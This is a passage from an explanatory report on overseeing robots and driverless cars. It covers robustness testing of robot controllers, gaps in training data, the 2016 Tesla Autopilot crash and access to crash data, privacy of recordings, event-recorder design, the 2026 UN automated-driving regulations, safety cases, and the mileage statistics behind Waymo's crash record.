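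Xiao and colleagues chose combinations that seriously degraded the performance of both of the best models in preliminary trials, so their results show how badly these models can fail but don't predict how they would perform in ordinary use. The more useful finding may be that X-VLA kept 52% of its success under the pair of changes but only 1% under the set of eight. A ranking of models under one combination can be useless for predicting their ranking under another.

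### How to test, and how each test can mislead

A sensible procedure is to list the conditions the robot may meet, vary them one at a time and then several together, examine how the robot moves as well as whether it succeeds, and then repeat the important trials on hardware.

The list should draw on the map of the robot's surroundings, incident reports and maintenance records. For the taped corridor, it might include torn tape, dim light, a wet floor that reflects the ceiling lamps and a camera knocked out of line. The usual mistake is to copy the list from earlier tests. Xiao and colleagues included a kind of change only if at least two earlier studies had reported it, which keeps the list realistic but leaves out whatever those studies missed. Cui and colleagues point out that earlier robustness tests had left out calibration between camera and arm, the strength of motor commands and how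 fast the controller runs.

The best way to test a single change is to run each trial twice from the same starting point, once with the change and once without, because averages alone can hide its effect. When Wang and colleagues turned the camera by up to two degrees, the overall success rate stayed the same, but four of the 80 pairs of trials went from success to failure and another four went from failure to success. An unchanged average could conceal dangerous new failures, such as a robot blocking a fire door.

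Testers also cannot assume that a larger change is always worse. Success fell by 19 percentage points when the camera turned by up to six degrees, but by only 14 at up to ten degrees. With 80 pairs, the difference could be due to chance, but success fell steadily on only one of the four tasks as the rotation increased. Testing several levels is safer than testing only the most extreme and assuming that the rest are fine.

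A robot can handle several changes separately and still fail when they occur together. Sawada and Kasahara tested this in 62,400 simulated trials. They changed the camera, lighting, starting position, image quality, motor response and wording of the instruction, first separately and then together, from the same starting points. With mild changes, the model VLA-JEPA failed in 13% of the combined trials. Three quarters of those failures came from starting points where it had passed all six separate tests. Likewise, a hospital robot might stop at tape on a dry floor and handle a wet floor without tape, but roll through tape on a wet floor.

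Some of those failures may be due to chance, because VLA-JEPA has a random element and would turn some successes into failures in every rerun. Chance is a weaker explanation for OpenVLA-OFT's results, because that model has no random element. At the middle level of change, it passed every single-change test but failed the combination in 13.5% of cases, and it failed at least one single-change test but passed the combination in another 13.75%. These results almost cancelled out, so comparing overall success rates would have missed changes in more than a quarter of the cases.

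Combined tests are hard to choose and interpret. Eleven kinds of change, each present or absent, give 2,048 combinations, so testers must choose a few and may miss the dangerous ones. When a robot fails with six changes at once, the result does not show which of them mattered, so testers have to remove changes one by one until the robot succeeds.

How the robot moves matters because a success score records only whether it reached the goal. By that score, a hospital robot fails if it waits at the tape and succeeds if it rolls through and delivers the medicine. Higham and colleagues describe an arm that dropped a bowl, picked it up again and was still scored as successful. On one set of tasks with a changed camera view, π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded almost equally often, at 70% and 68%, but somebody standing next to the arm would notice a difference in how they moved. In its successful trials,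 π0.5 typically took 22.5% longer than with the normal view and moved 24% more jerkily, while VLANeXt took 4% longer and was 3% jerkier.

Smooth movement does not guarantee that a robot will complete its task either. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) studied 450 simulated episodes with three controllers. In one task, two arms had to pass a cube between them, and the ACT controller failed in 19 of 50 attempts. Checks for excessive speed predicted these failures no better than chance, because the arms were making physically normal movements that did not accomplish the task. The frequency of direction reversals was the best predictor for all three controllers, and engineers can build failure alarms on such measures. Jerkiness predicted failure well for one controller but not at all for another. Measures of movement alone cannot detect when a robot is moving steadily towards the wrong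 object.

The last step is to repeat trials on a real machine. Morgan and colleagues reproduced five of their simulated tasks on hardware under seven conditions, with 20 trials each. Simulation results accounted for about half of the variation in success on hardware (R² = 0.49) and overstated success where performance was weak, with 20% success on hardware corresponding to 32% in simulation on their fitted line. Simulation better predicted how much of its normal success the robot would keep after a change, with an average error of 12 percentage points. It is therefore more useful for finding which conditions reduce success than for estimating a failure rate, though this evidence comes from one controller.

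Hardware trials are slow, so testers usually run few of them. Ten successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. How many trials would justify a permit is a separate statistical question. Testers also tend to use a new, freshly calibrated robot. Given what Cui and colleagues found, they should include one that has been in use for a year and has repeatedly collided with trolleys.

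### What better models and data have fixed

Newer models cope better with change. OpenVLA-OFT, VLANeXt and π0.5 all succeeded about 98% or 99% of the time on the one set of unchanged tasks that Higham and colleagues gave to all three. Across the seven kinds of change, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 68%, VLANeXt 82% and π0.5 90%. In *VLA-GAUGE*, π0.5 succeeded in 57% of trials in new scenes, while no other model exceeded 34%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that π0.5 benefited from more varied training data, or from its design. Its size does not explain the lead, because five of the other models were at least twice as large.

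Morgan and colleagues also credit broad training data with making robots more robust to change. Changes in appearance and camera position reduced the success rate of π0.5, which had learned from large amounts of web data, by 8% to 10% on average, and that of ACT, which had not, by about 29%. However, π0.5 succeeded less often than ACT when nothing had changed, so a buyer with one fixed task in a stable room might reasonably prefer ACT.

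Targeted training can fix specific weaknesses. When Xiao and colleagues trained π0.5 on variations of scenes that every model had failed, its score on similar scenes held back for testing rose by 72 points. Its score under one combination of changes rose by 32 points, compared with 11 after training on single changes. The gains are large, but the tests used only six and eleven held-back scenes.

Such repairs may not extend to other faults. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that had extra training on changed scenes. The extra training raised the success rate with a moved camera from 59% to 79%, but made almost no difference under faults that leave the camera image unchanged, such as wrong calibration or motors that respond too strongly.

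Camera position and the robot's own starting position remain common weak points. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 scored 97% on standard tasks but 80% when conditions were changed. It scored about 95% with different lighting, 66% with a different camera view and 61% with a different starting position. The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 58% with camera changes and 60% with changes to the robot, although the best of them reached 85% across all the changes tested. Dimming the light leaves a bowl in the same place in the image, but after the camera moves, the same place in the image calls for a different movement. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven models' scores fell from 79–97% to 40–63%, and blocking part of the view lowered them most.

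None of these percentages apply to a driverless taxi, which has different software and a different job, or even to a hospital robot that only has to drive and stop. But failure rates for these robots become unreliable in the same ways, and the same test procedure applies. Tests of a repair, such as Waymo's update for closed freeway lanes, should cover the situation that prompted it as well as different cone layouts, lighting and traffic, varied separately and together.

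## Controlling the data the robot learns from and collects

When tests show that a robot rolls through tape on a wet floor, the fix usually starts with data. Someone has to record or simulate taped-off wet floors, label the recordings and retrain the controller. The robots then return to work and record more data, and the developer selects some of it for training the next version. Gaps in the data can arise at any of these stages, so an overseer has something to request at each one.

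### A rare situation in a large dataset

A very large dataset can still leave a robot unprepared for rare situations. Suppose a developer's hospital robots have recorded a million trips but encountered a taped-off corridor on only 100 of them.

If 80 of 100 collected trips with warning tape come from one hospital that uses yellow tape, the controller may learn to stop for yellow strips in that building and ignore red-and-white tape elsewhere. An overseer should ask how often each hazardous situation occurs in the data and in how many different places, because the total number of trips doesn't measure either. The count should also separate the robots' own trips from demonstrations, in which a person steers, because demonstrations rarely include recoveries from mistakes.

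Developers cannot keep all the data their robots collect. A self-driving car can already generate a gigabyte each second, according to Stilgoe. If the hospital developer keeps a random 5% of trips, about five trips with tape remain among 50,000. Keeping every trip on which the robot braked hard or a person stepped in would save more of them, but it would miss trips on which the robot rolled through tape without detecting it. The overseer should ask for the selection rule and compare its results with somebody else's records. A cleaning log of when staff taped off corridors, for example, would show which trips the rule missed.

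Labellers then mark what each image contains. If they mark the tape as a harmless floor marking on two of the five trips, 99.996% of all trips still have correct labels, but the labels for the tape are inconsistent. Overseers should ask for the labelling instructions and for error rates by category. Some developers train on a human driver's steering instead. Stilgoe reports that the chip maker Nvidia does this. A controller trained this way may copy the driver's bad habits along with the good ones.

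Training usually reduces the average error over all examples. A controller that mishandled only the five tape trips would be right on 99.99% of trips, so learning to handle tape would barely reduce the average error. A test on randomly chosen trips can easily miss the problem too. The overseer should ask for a separate score for taped corridors and a record of which dataset produced which software version. Developers can give rare examples extra weight, although repeating five trips a thousand times mostly teaches the controller about those five corridors. Recording another million trips and sampling them in the same way would add only about five more tape trips.

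Once the robot is in service, its behaviour affects what it records next. If the hospital has the dispatch software avoid closed corridors after early mistakes, patients are safer, but the robots stop encountering tape, so the next dataset contains even less of it. The weakness reappears when a cleaner tapes off a corridor without telling the dispatcher. An overseer should ask what workarounds staff have adopted and whether staff corrections reach the developer as training data.

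Developers disagree about how to build a controller that copes with rare cases. Stilgoe reports that the founder of Mobileye, which supplied Tesla with camera-based driving software, thought a single end-to-end network could improve on average while still failing in a tiny but vital fraction of situations. Mobileye preferred separate subsystems for pedestrians, lanes and signs, though it had a commercial interest in this view. The choice also matters for the hospital, because a developer can train a separate tape detector on photographs of tape from anywhere, whereas an end-to-end controller needs examples of what to do about the tape.

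### Who learned from the 2016 Tesla crash

The developer holds nearly everything an overseer would want to see in this loop. Stilgoe calls this the privatisation of learning. Drivers and other road users supply the experience, while the company decides what the data mean and who may see them. Tesla's customers, for instance, agree to share their cars' data with the company. The magazine *Consumer Reports* once called for a moratorium on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla replied that it made decisions "on the basis of real-world data, not speculation by media", but the magazine had no way to check those data.

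That exchange followed a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S when a truck turned left across the highway in front of him. Neither he nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, and the impact tore off the roof and killed him.

Tesla told drivers using Autopilot, which was not a driverless system, to keep their hands on the wheel. But Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of Brown's 41-minute trip, and the car sensed his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. These figures come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had described Autopilot users as expert trainers for the system. Brown made no input in the last 1 minute 51 seconds, so the software could not learn from his trip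 how a driver should respond to the truck.

The NTSB became aware of the crash only when the regulator, NHTSA, opened a defect investigation on 28 June. The organisations involved then drew different lessons:

- Florida police blamed the truck driver for failing to give way.
- NHTSA found no defect, because manufacturers had not designed the emergency brakes of that period for crossing traffic. It advised drivers to read their manuals.
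- The NTSB blamed the truck driver and Brown's inattention, but added that Autopilot's design had let him disengage for long periods and use it in ways that Tesla had warned against.
- Tesla changed its software in September 2016. The update warned drivers sooner at highway speeds and locked them out of automatic steering after three warnings. It also relied more on radar, which Stilgoe notes is better than a camera at spotting a white truck against a white sky.

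Tesla could act within five months because it had the data. Other manufacturers waited sixteen months for the NTSB's findings, and even the NTSB could not find out why the car had failed to detect the truck. Tesla gave the NTSB 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash, but investigators needed Tesla's own software to read the data, and the images recovered from the car did not show the crash. One NTSB employee said the data showed that the car had not detected the truck but were "not sufficient to let us know why".

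Stilgoe's model for improvement is aviation, where regulators require flight recorders and investigators share what they find. He argues that if cars learn better when a fleet pools its experience, it is reasonable to expect companies to share what they learn with each other. The NTSB recommended standard recorders and a standard format for reporting crashes, incidents and miles driven. Crash counts are hard to interpret without the mileage.

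A company may have the data and still not learn enough from them. After Tesla's update, drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019, another Tesla under partial automation collided with a semitrailer at a Florida intersection, killing one person, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Sharing data helps most when a regulator can also require changes.

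### Objections to sharing

Industry representatives have replied that driving data are commercially valuable and must remain proprietary, except where safety is a priority. That exception is broad, because records of near misses and odd situations are among the most useful for safety and the most expensive to collect. But companies have less reason to pay for collecting these records if they must give them to competitors. Sharing also raises privacy objections, because footage from a street or hospital ward shows people who never agreed to let one manufacturer use it, let alone all of them.

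Data may also be of little use outside the system that produced them. When Tesla fitted new sensors, its software performed worse for a while as it learned to use them, so experience did not transfer fully even between two generations of Tesla's own cars.

Definitions cause similar problems. California required companies to report "disengagements", moments when the self-driving software fails and a person has to take over, but largely let each company decide what counted. Tesla reported that its four test cars had driven 550 miles in 2016 and disengaged about every three miles. It also claimed that its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot, but it included none of those miles in the report.

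These objections are strongest against sharing raw recordings. A company could instead share a description of the situation, such as a white trailer crossing a divided highway on a clear afternoon with no vehicle ahead. Competitors could rebuild the scene in simulation with their own sensors, without seeing anyone's face or the first company's software. But a description may leave out the detail that caused the failure, so anyone investigating a particular crash still needs the recordings.

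### Duties to share data in 2025 and 2026

The US rules have produced the most public information so far. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the reports. Competitors can also read the agency's recall files, though Waymo's filing on the closed lanes does not establish where the fault originated.

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, with some protection for trade secrets. A hospital that buys or leases a delivery robot could therefore ask for its sensor readings, but generally not for information the manufacturer has derived from them. An outside investigator would usually need the hospital to share the data.

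The United Nations adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026). Manufacturers will have to monitor and report how their vehicles perform in service. They must also fit a data storage system and make its safety-relevant records available for oversight (UN News, 2026). These duties have not yet produced any crash data, but data shared earlier helped with the drafting. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that China contributed testing and real-world data.

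How useful the UN rules are in practice will depend on the details of access. In May 2026, officials were still preparing guidance on what "readily accessible" means, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The rules cover motor vehicles, so a hospital outside the EU that wants its robot's data should write access to it into the purchase contract.

### People who did not choose to be recorded

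A driverless taxi films pedestrians, number plates and front doors. A home robot may record a family's voices, floor plan and visitors, and a hospital robot passes patients in their beds. Perlo and colleagues argue that such machines raise greater privacy concerns than fixed cameras and microphones because they move around and carry more sensors. Developers may also train future models on the recordings without the informed consent of the people in them.

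Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that records identifiable people needs their consent or another legal basis. It must tell people about the recording, collect no more data than its purpose requires and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Health data have stricter protection. An organisation must also assess the risks before it starts large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places. If it films a corridor so that its robot can avoid collisions, it cannot assume it may use the same footage to train its next model. The regulation exempts purely household activity, which covers a robot's owner but not a manufacturer that collects the footage. The United States relies more on state laws and rules for particular sectors, so a bystander's rights depend on where the robot is.

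Labelling a robot's images can expose the people in them to strangers. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers in Venezuela had posted images from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum in online groups. One image showed a woman on a toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent the images to a contractor for labelling. It said the robots were special development models and the people who had them at home had signed agreements. But such an agreement does not establish whether a child or visitor in the same home has consented.

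A company's own staff can also misuse recordings. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had passed around private images from customers' cars. That year, the Dutch data protection authority closed an investigation into Tesla's Sentry Mode, which uses a parked car's cameras to guard it, after Tesla limited when the cameras record. The authority held the car's owner, not Tesla, legally responsible for the footage. A hospital should not assume that its supplier will be responsible for what a robot films.

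An overseer should ask who receives the footage at each stage, including labelling contractors, and when they delete it. Blurring faces before labelling would have made the Roomba images less harmful. But blurring can also remove information the controller needs, such as whether a pedestrian is looking towards the car.

### What an event recorder should log

Accident investigators also need some of the same recordings. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The device would continuously record sensor readings and the robot's internal status so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident.

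Suppose a hospital robot rolls through tape and hits a cleaner. The table shows what an investigator could not establish if an item were missing and no other evidence replaced it.

| Item in the log | What remains unknown without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, such as camera images | Whether the tape was in the camera's view |
| Software version | Which controller was running, and which other robots may have the same fault |
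| Chosen action and actual movement | Whether the controller ordered the robot forward or the brakes failed |
| Human commands and interventions | Whether a nurse or remote worker told the robot to continue |
| Accurate times | Whether that command came before or after the robot crossed the tape |

If the log contains the complete inputs and the exact software version, the developer can rerun a frozen controller with the tape erased from the images and see whether the robot would have acted differently. This is a form of the counterfactual test that *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recommends for deciding whether one event caused another. If the controller chooses partly at random, the log must also include the random numbers. The developer must also keep old versions of its software, which a regulator would have to require.

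A staged accident shows the effect of a missing item. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out two incidents in a warehouse. In one, a man wearing a powered exoskeleton scuffled with a colleague, who fell. In the other, the exoskeleton lost power and a box fell on the wearer. Two volunteer investigators then interviewed the witnesses and read the log.

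The loss of power was obvious because every value in the log dropped to zero. But an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor readings. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed his colleague, but the investigators could not be confident without those readings. This was a single staged case, but the data loss was real, so a recorder should raise an alarm when an input stops.

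The draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) would leave larger gaps. It requires the robot's name, its manufacturer and a responsible person, but makes the version number, sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's decisions optional. A log could therefore meet the standard and still lack most of the items in the table. The suggested recording intervals are two seconds for movement and ten seconds or more for camera images. A hospital robot moving at one metre per second could approach the tape, cross it and hit someone between two images. A car at the speed of Brown's Tesla would travel about 66 metres between two movement records.

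### How long to keep the records and who may read them

According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data before new data overwrite the old, and car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds. An April 2026 proposal for the UN rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after.

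The choice of trigger matters as much as the length of the recording. In the Williston crash, the airbags deployed when the car hit a utility pole, about 8.4 seconds after it hit the trailer. If airbag deployment had been the only trigger, a recording of the previous seven seconds would have started 1.4 seconds after the car hit the trailer and missed the approach to the truck.

Hospital staff may notice an injury hours after the robot has moved on, so its recorder needs a longer memory and a button anyone can press to save recent recordings. Keeping continuous video for weeks would give investigators the footage they need, but it would also create a large store of footage of patients. A reasonable compromise is to keep movements, commands and software versions for months, and to delete images after a day or so unless someone reports an incident.

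Access to the log should not depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. The NTSB concluded that nobody could analyse or verify data from highly automated systems without the manufacturer's involvement. It wanted the data to be readily available to at least its own investigators and NHTSA. US rules already required any conventional crash recorder a manufacturer fitted to be readable by outsiders, but Brown's Tesla had none. Even if it had, the 15 measurements such a recorder must take would not have shown whether the driver or the software was in control. After a later crash, the NTSB was still calling for recording requirements for automated driving.

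For a hospital robot, investigators and the regulator should have direct access to the recordings, and an injured person should be able to obtain the relevant part. Managers' access should be more limited, because a log of human interventions also records how nurses work. *Robot Accident Investigation* notes that safety teams in other industries usually keep their information away from line management and disciplinary processes so that staff will speak openly. A nurse who expects a reprimand for waving the robot through tape has good reason not to press the button that saves the recording.

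## Deciding whether the safety evidence justifies a permit

An official deciding whether to permit a driverless taxi service may have thousands of pages of test results, crash reports and hazard analyses, most of which the applicant wrote. A hospital manager deciding whether to let a delivery robot start its rounds usually has far less to read. Neither can wait for complete evidence, because some of it comes only from years of operation.

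It helps to do the work in a fixed order. The official first defines the operating domain (the places, conditions and tasks the permit will cover) and chooses a standard of acceptable risk. The official then reviews the company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot meets the standard in that domain. After that, the official audits the safety management system (the procedures by which the company finds, reduces and tracks risks), arranges independent tests and writes the permit's conditions. An official who reads the safety case first is likely to judge the robot by the standard the company picked.

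The official should establish the operating domain first, because safety evidence counts only for the conditions that produced it. Waymo's published crash comparison, for example, uses a human benchmark that leaves out freeways, so it cannot support a freeway permit. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes draft UN driving rules that require a manufacturer to state the geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic in which its system is meant to work. For a freeway, the official should also ask whether the domain includes lanes that a crew closes at night. If it does, the company must provide evidence of how its taxis handle cones. If it doesn't, the company has to show how a taxi detects that a closure has begun and what it does next.

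### Three standards of acceptable risk

The UN rules use the standard "no unreasonable risk", and US vehicle law already contains a similar phrase. The standard can cover any hazard, including one that no human driver would create, but it is vague. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when officials and industry were drafting guidance on the UN rules, the engineering association SAE proposed that a performance problem should count as unreasonable only after an analysis of how often it occurs and how badly it could hurt someone. That is sensible, but it doesn't give the official a numerical threshold.

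Regulators can measure whether a system is "better than the average human driver" because police records show how often people crash. But that average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) argued that this makes the standard far too low. In a joint report, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales compared it with two stricter standards: a competent and careful driver, and a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some people they consulted thought all three were too low.

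The UN rules compare automated driving systems with a competent and careful driver. Nobody keeps crash statistics for such drivers, so each manufacturer must work out what one would do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which manufacturers explain their own method and no method counts as better than another. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it.

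A third standard is that no group should end up worse off. Suppose driverless taxis cut a city's yearly traffic injuries from 1,000 to 500, but injuries to cyclists rise from 50 to 80. The service is much safer than the average driver, but cyclists now bear more risk while others get the benefit. The law commissions discussed this problem as equity in the distribution of risk.

If the city treated the third standard as an absolute veto, it would have 500 more injuries a year. The taxis could also fail the standard by chance. An official who compares twenty groups whose true risk has not changed, at the usual 5% significance level, should expect one of them to show a difference. It seems better to use group figures as a reason to investigate and set conditions, such as keeping the taxis off streets with narrow cycle lanes until the cause is known.

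An official can apply all three standards, since each addresses a different problem. The comparison with humans limits total harm, and the comparison between groups shows who bears it. Neither would catch a rare hazard that has not yet hurt anyone, such as a driverless taxi driving among road workers, so the official also needs the vaguer test of unreasonable risk.

### A safety case for one corridor

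HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a study for the UK transport department, proposed that companies submit a safety case report to the regulator. Each submission would describe the vehicles and how they operate, and include the hazard analysis, the test results and evidence about the company's safety management. It would also contain the safety argument, which explains why this evidence is enough to support the claims.

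To see why the argument matters, suppose a supplier claims that its delivery robot is acceptably safe around taped-off corridors on three hospital floors. The supplier argues that a closed corridor can lead to harm only if the robot goes through the tape and hits someone, or stops and delivers a patient's medicine late. The supplier then supports three smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
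|---|---|---|
| The robot stops at tape | 600 approaches on the real robot, with no crossings | Every approach used the same yellow tape at waist height |
| If it does cross, it does not injure anyone | Contact forces measured on a standing dummy at full speed | A cleaner may be kneeling on the floor |
| If it stops, someone delivers the medicine in time | Staff answered 95% of requests within five minutes | The trial covered only day shifts |

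The last column lists reasons why each claim might be false even if the evidence is true. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call these reasons defeaters, and their method, Assurance 2.0, makes them part of the safety case, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains. Whoever writes the safety case has to record each defeater and either answer it or narrow the claim. Here the supplier could test other tapes, or the hospital could agree to buy only the yellow kind.

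The argument can also fail by omitting a hazard. A robot that stops at the tape may block a trolley carrying a patient to surgery, which is not one of the two ways of causing harm that the supplier listed. More evidence for the three smaller claims would not reveal this omission. A reviewer should therefore look for hazards missing from the argument before checking the numbers, and a hazard analysis such as STPA is a good way to find them.

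### What the UN driving rules demand

The largest attempt to build permits around safety cases is a pair of UN regulations on automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The UN's vehicle standards forum voted for both on 24 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them told the forum that the regulations rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

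The draft global regulation does contain performance requirements, but they are qualitative. One of them, which Sidley quotes, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system). No test can show that a car will never do this. The manufacturer instead has to argue that the remaining risk is below the unreasonable level, with evidence from three kinds of test:

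- In simulation, the manufacturer can run many dangerous situations. It has to show that its simulator is credible and that it understands where the simulator's results stop being reliable.
- On a test track, it can stage a dangerous situation with a real car and repeat it.
- On public roads, the car meets people and conditions that nobody staged.

Authorities assess whether the test environments are suitable and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Under the draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, an assessor can judge whether the tests cover enough by looking at the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, none of which is sufficient alone. For tests of how the car falls back to a safe state, the drafters removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. The manufacturer explains its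 choice of scenarios and justifies their number. If the car collides with something during testing, SAE's proposed text would require the manufacturer to analyse the cause and, if the driving system contributed, to show before approval that it has dealt with the problem.

The safety management system covers development, production, deployment and the period after, and both internal and external auditors examine it periodically. To go beyond reviewing procedures, an auditor can trace how the company handled one hazard. At Waymo, for example, the auditor could ask who saw the reports of closed-lane incursions in April 2026, how serious they judged the problem to be, and what they changed before another incursion on 18 May. The auditor would learn more from the answers about how the company would handle the next unforeseen hazard than from a track test with cones.

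There are good reasons to rely on audits. Engineers can tune a car to pass a published test, and a test set today may measure the wrong thing after the software changes. The AAMVA (2026), which represents US motor vehicle administrators, supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. But a fixed test holds every manufacturer to the same standard and gives courts a definite requirement to enforce, while an audit's value depends on the auditor's skill and independence.

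At a meeting in October 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no assessment instructions, and assessment instructions that correspond to no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan asked at the same meeting how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, because investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident involving one. The motoring federation FIA called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

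### Who has to follow them

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, so one careless authority could let a car into many countries. After the June vote, a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave members six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. It will not bind a member that objects or that gives notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation on that date.

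The global regulation falls under a 1998 agreement to which the United States is a party. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each signatory is expected to start adopting some or all of the text, or give written notice of why it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

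This matters for permits because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts once they are on the road. In practice, states decide who may run a driverless service, and *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes them as the primary operational governors of automated driving. A state official can still ask for everything in the UN rules. The EU's approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, already require manufacturers' documents to show that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable safety risks.

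Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles. A hospital can still borrow the method for its robots.

### How many miles a clean record needs

A company may argue that its robots are safe because they have never hurt anyone. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the robots have been working.

Suppose harmful events occur independently, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of seeing none in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

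e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

In the supplier's tests, the robot completed 600 approaches without crossing the tape. This shows, with 95% confidence, that it crosses less than about once in 200 approaches, because at any higher rate a clean record would have had less than about a 5% chance. The result applies only to approaches like the ones the supplier tested.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to driving. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

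Even a much safer fleet would probably fail this test. A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would average about 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have about a 22% chance of having none. A single death raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so roughly 435 million miles in total would then be needed to support the same conclusion.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million that seemed out of reach in 2016. This does not settle whether they have a lower death rate than human drivers, because the 275 million applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers every kind of US road, while Waymo operates mainly in cities.

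Evidence about less severe outcomes accumulates much faster because they are more common. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the mildest kinds of collision. The report also notes that a company needs fewer miles to establish a larger true difference.

If a city permits 100 taxis and each drives 50,000 miles a year, the fleet will drive 5 million miles a year. Using the human crash rates that Waymo publishes for its cities, it would take 0.8 million miles without an injury crash, or about two months, to show that the fleet matches human drivers on those crashes. For crashes with a serious injury or death, it would take 14 million miles, or nearly three years. For deaths alone, using the old national rate, it would take 55 years. The city can learn a good deal about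 ordinary injuries before it lets the fleet grow, but it will have to judge the risk of deaths mostly from other evidence.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that failures are independent. A software update can change the rate, so it is unclear how much older miles still count. A fault shared across vehicles makes failures cluster, so even 275 million failure-free miles would not rule out many crashes in one week.

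### What the robotaxi record shows

The largest comparison comes from Waymo itself. It compares the crashes Waymo must report to NHTSA with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, regardless of fault. The human crash rate is weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places over the same period.

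| Comparison | Outcome | Driverless cars against the human benchmark | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with any reported injury | 0.67 against 3.77 per million miles, 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 against 0.21 per million miles, 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Crashes that police would normally record | 64 crashes, 68% fewer | 59% to 75% fewer |

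The intervals come from applying a standard method for rare events to the crash counts. They leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is larger. The serious-injury figure is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report, so the three could become four or five, but the reduction would still be large.

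IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, though the two studies covered different amounts of driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars also had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The comparison with newer cars shows that modern braking aids explain little of the difference.

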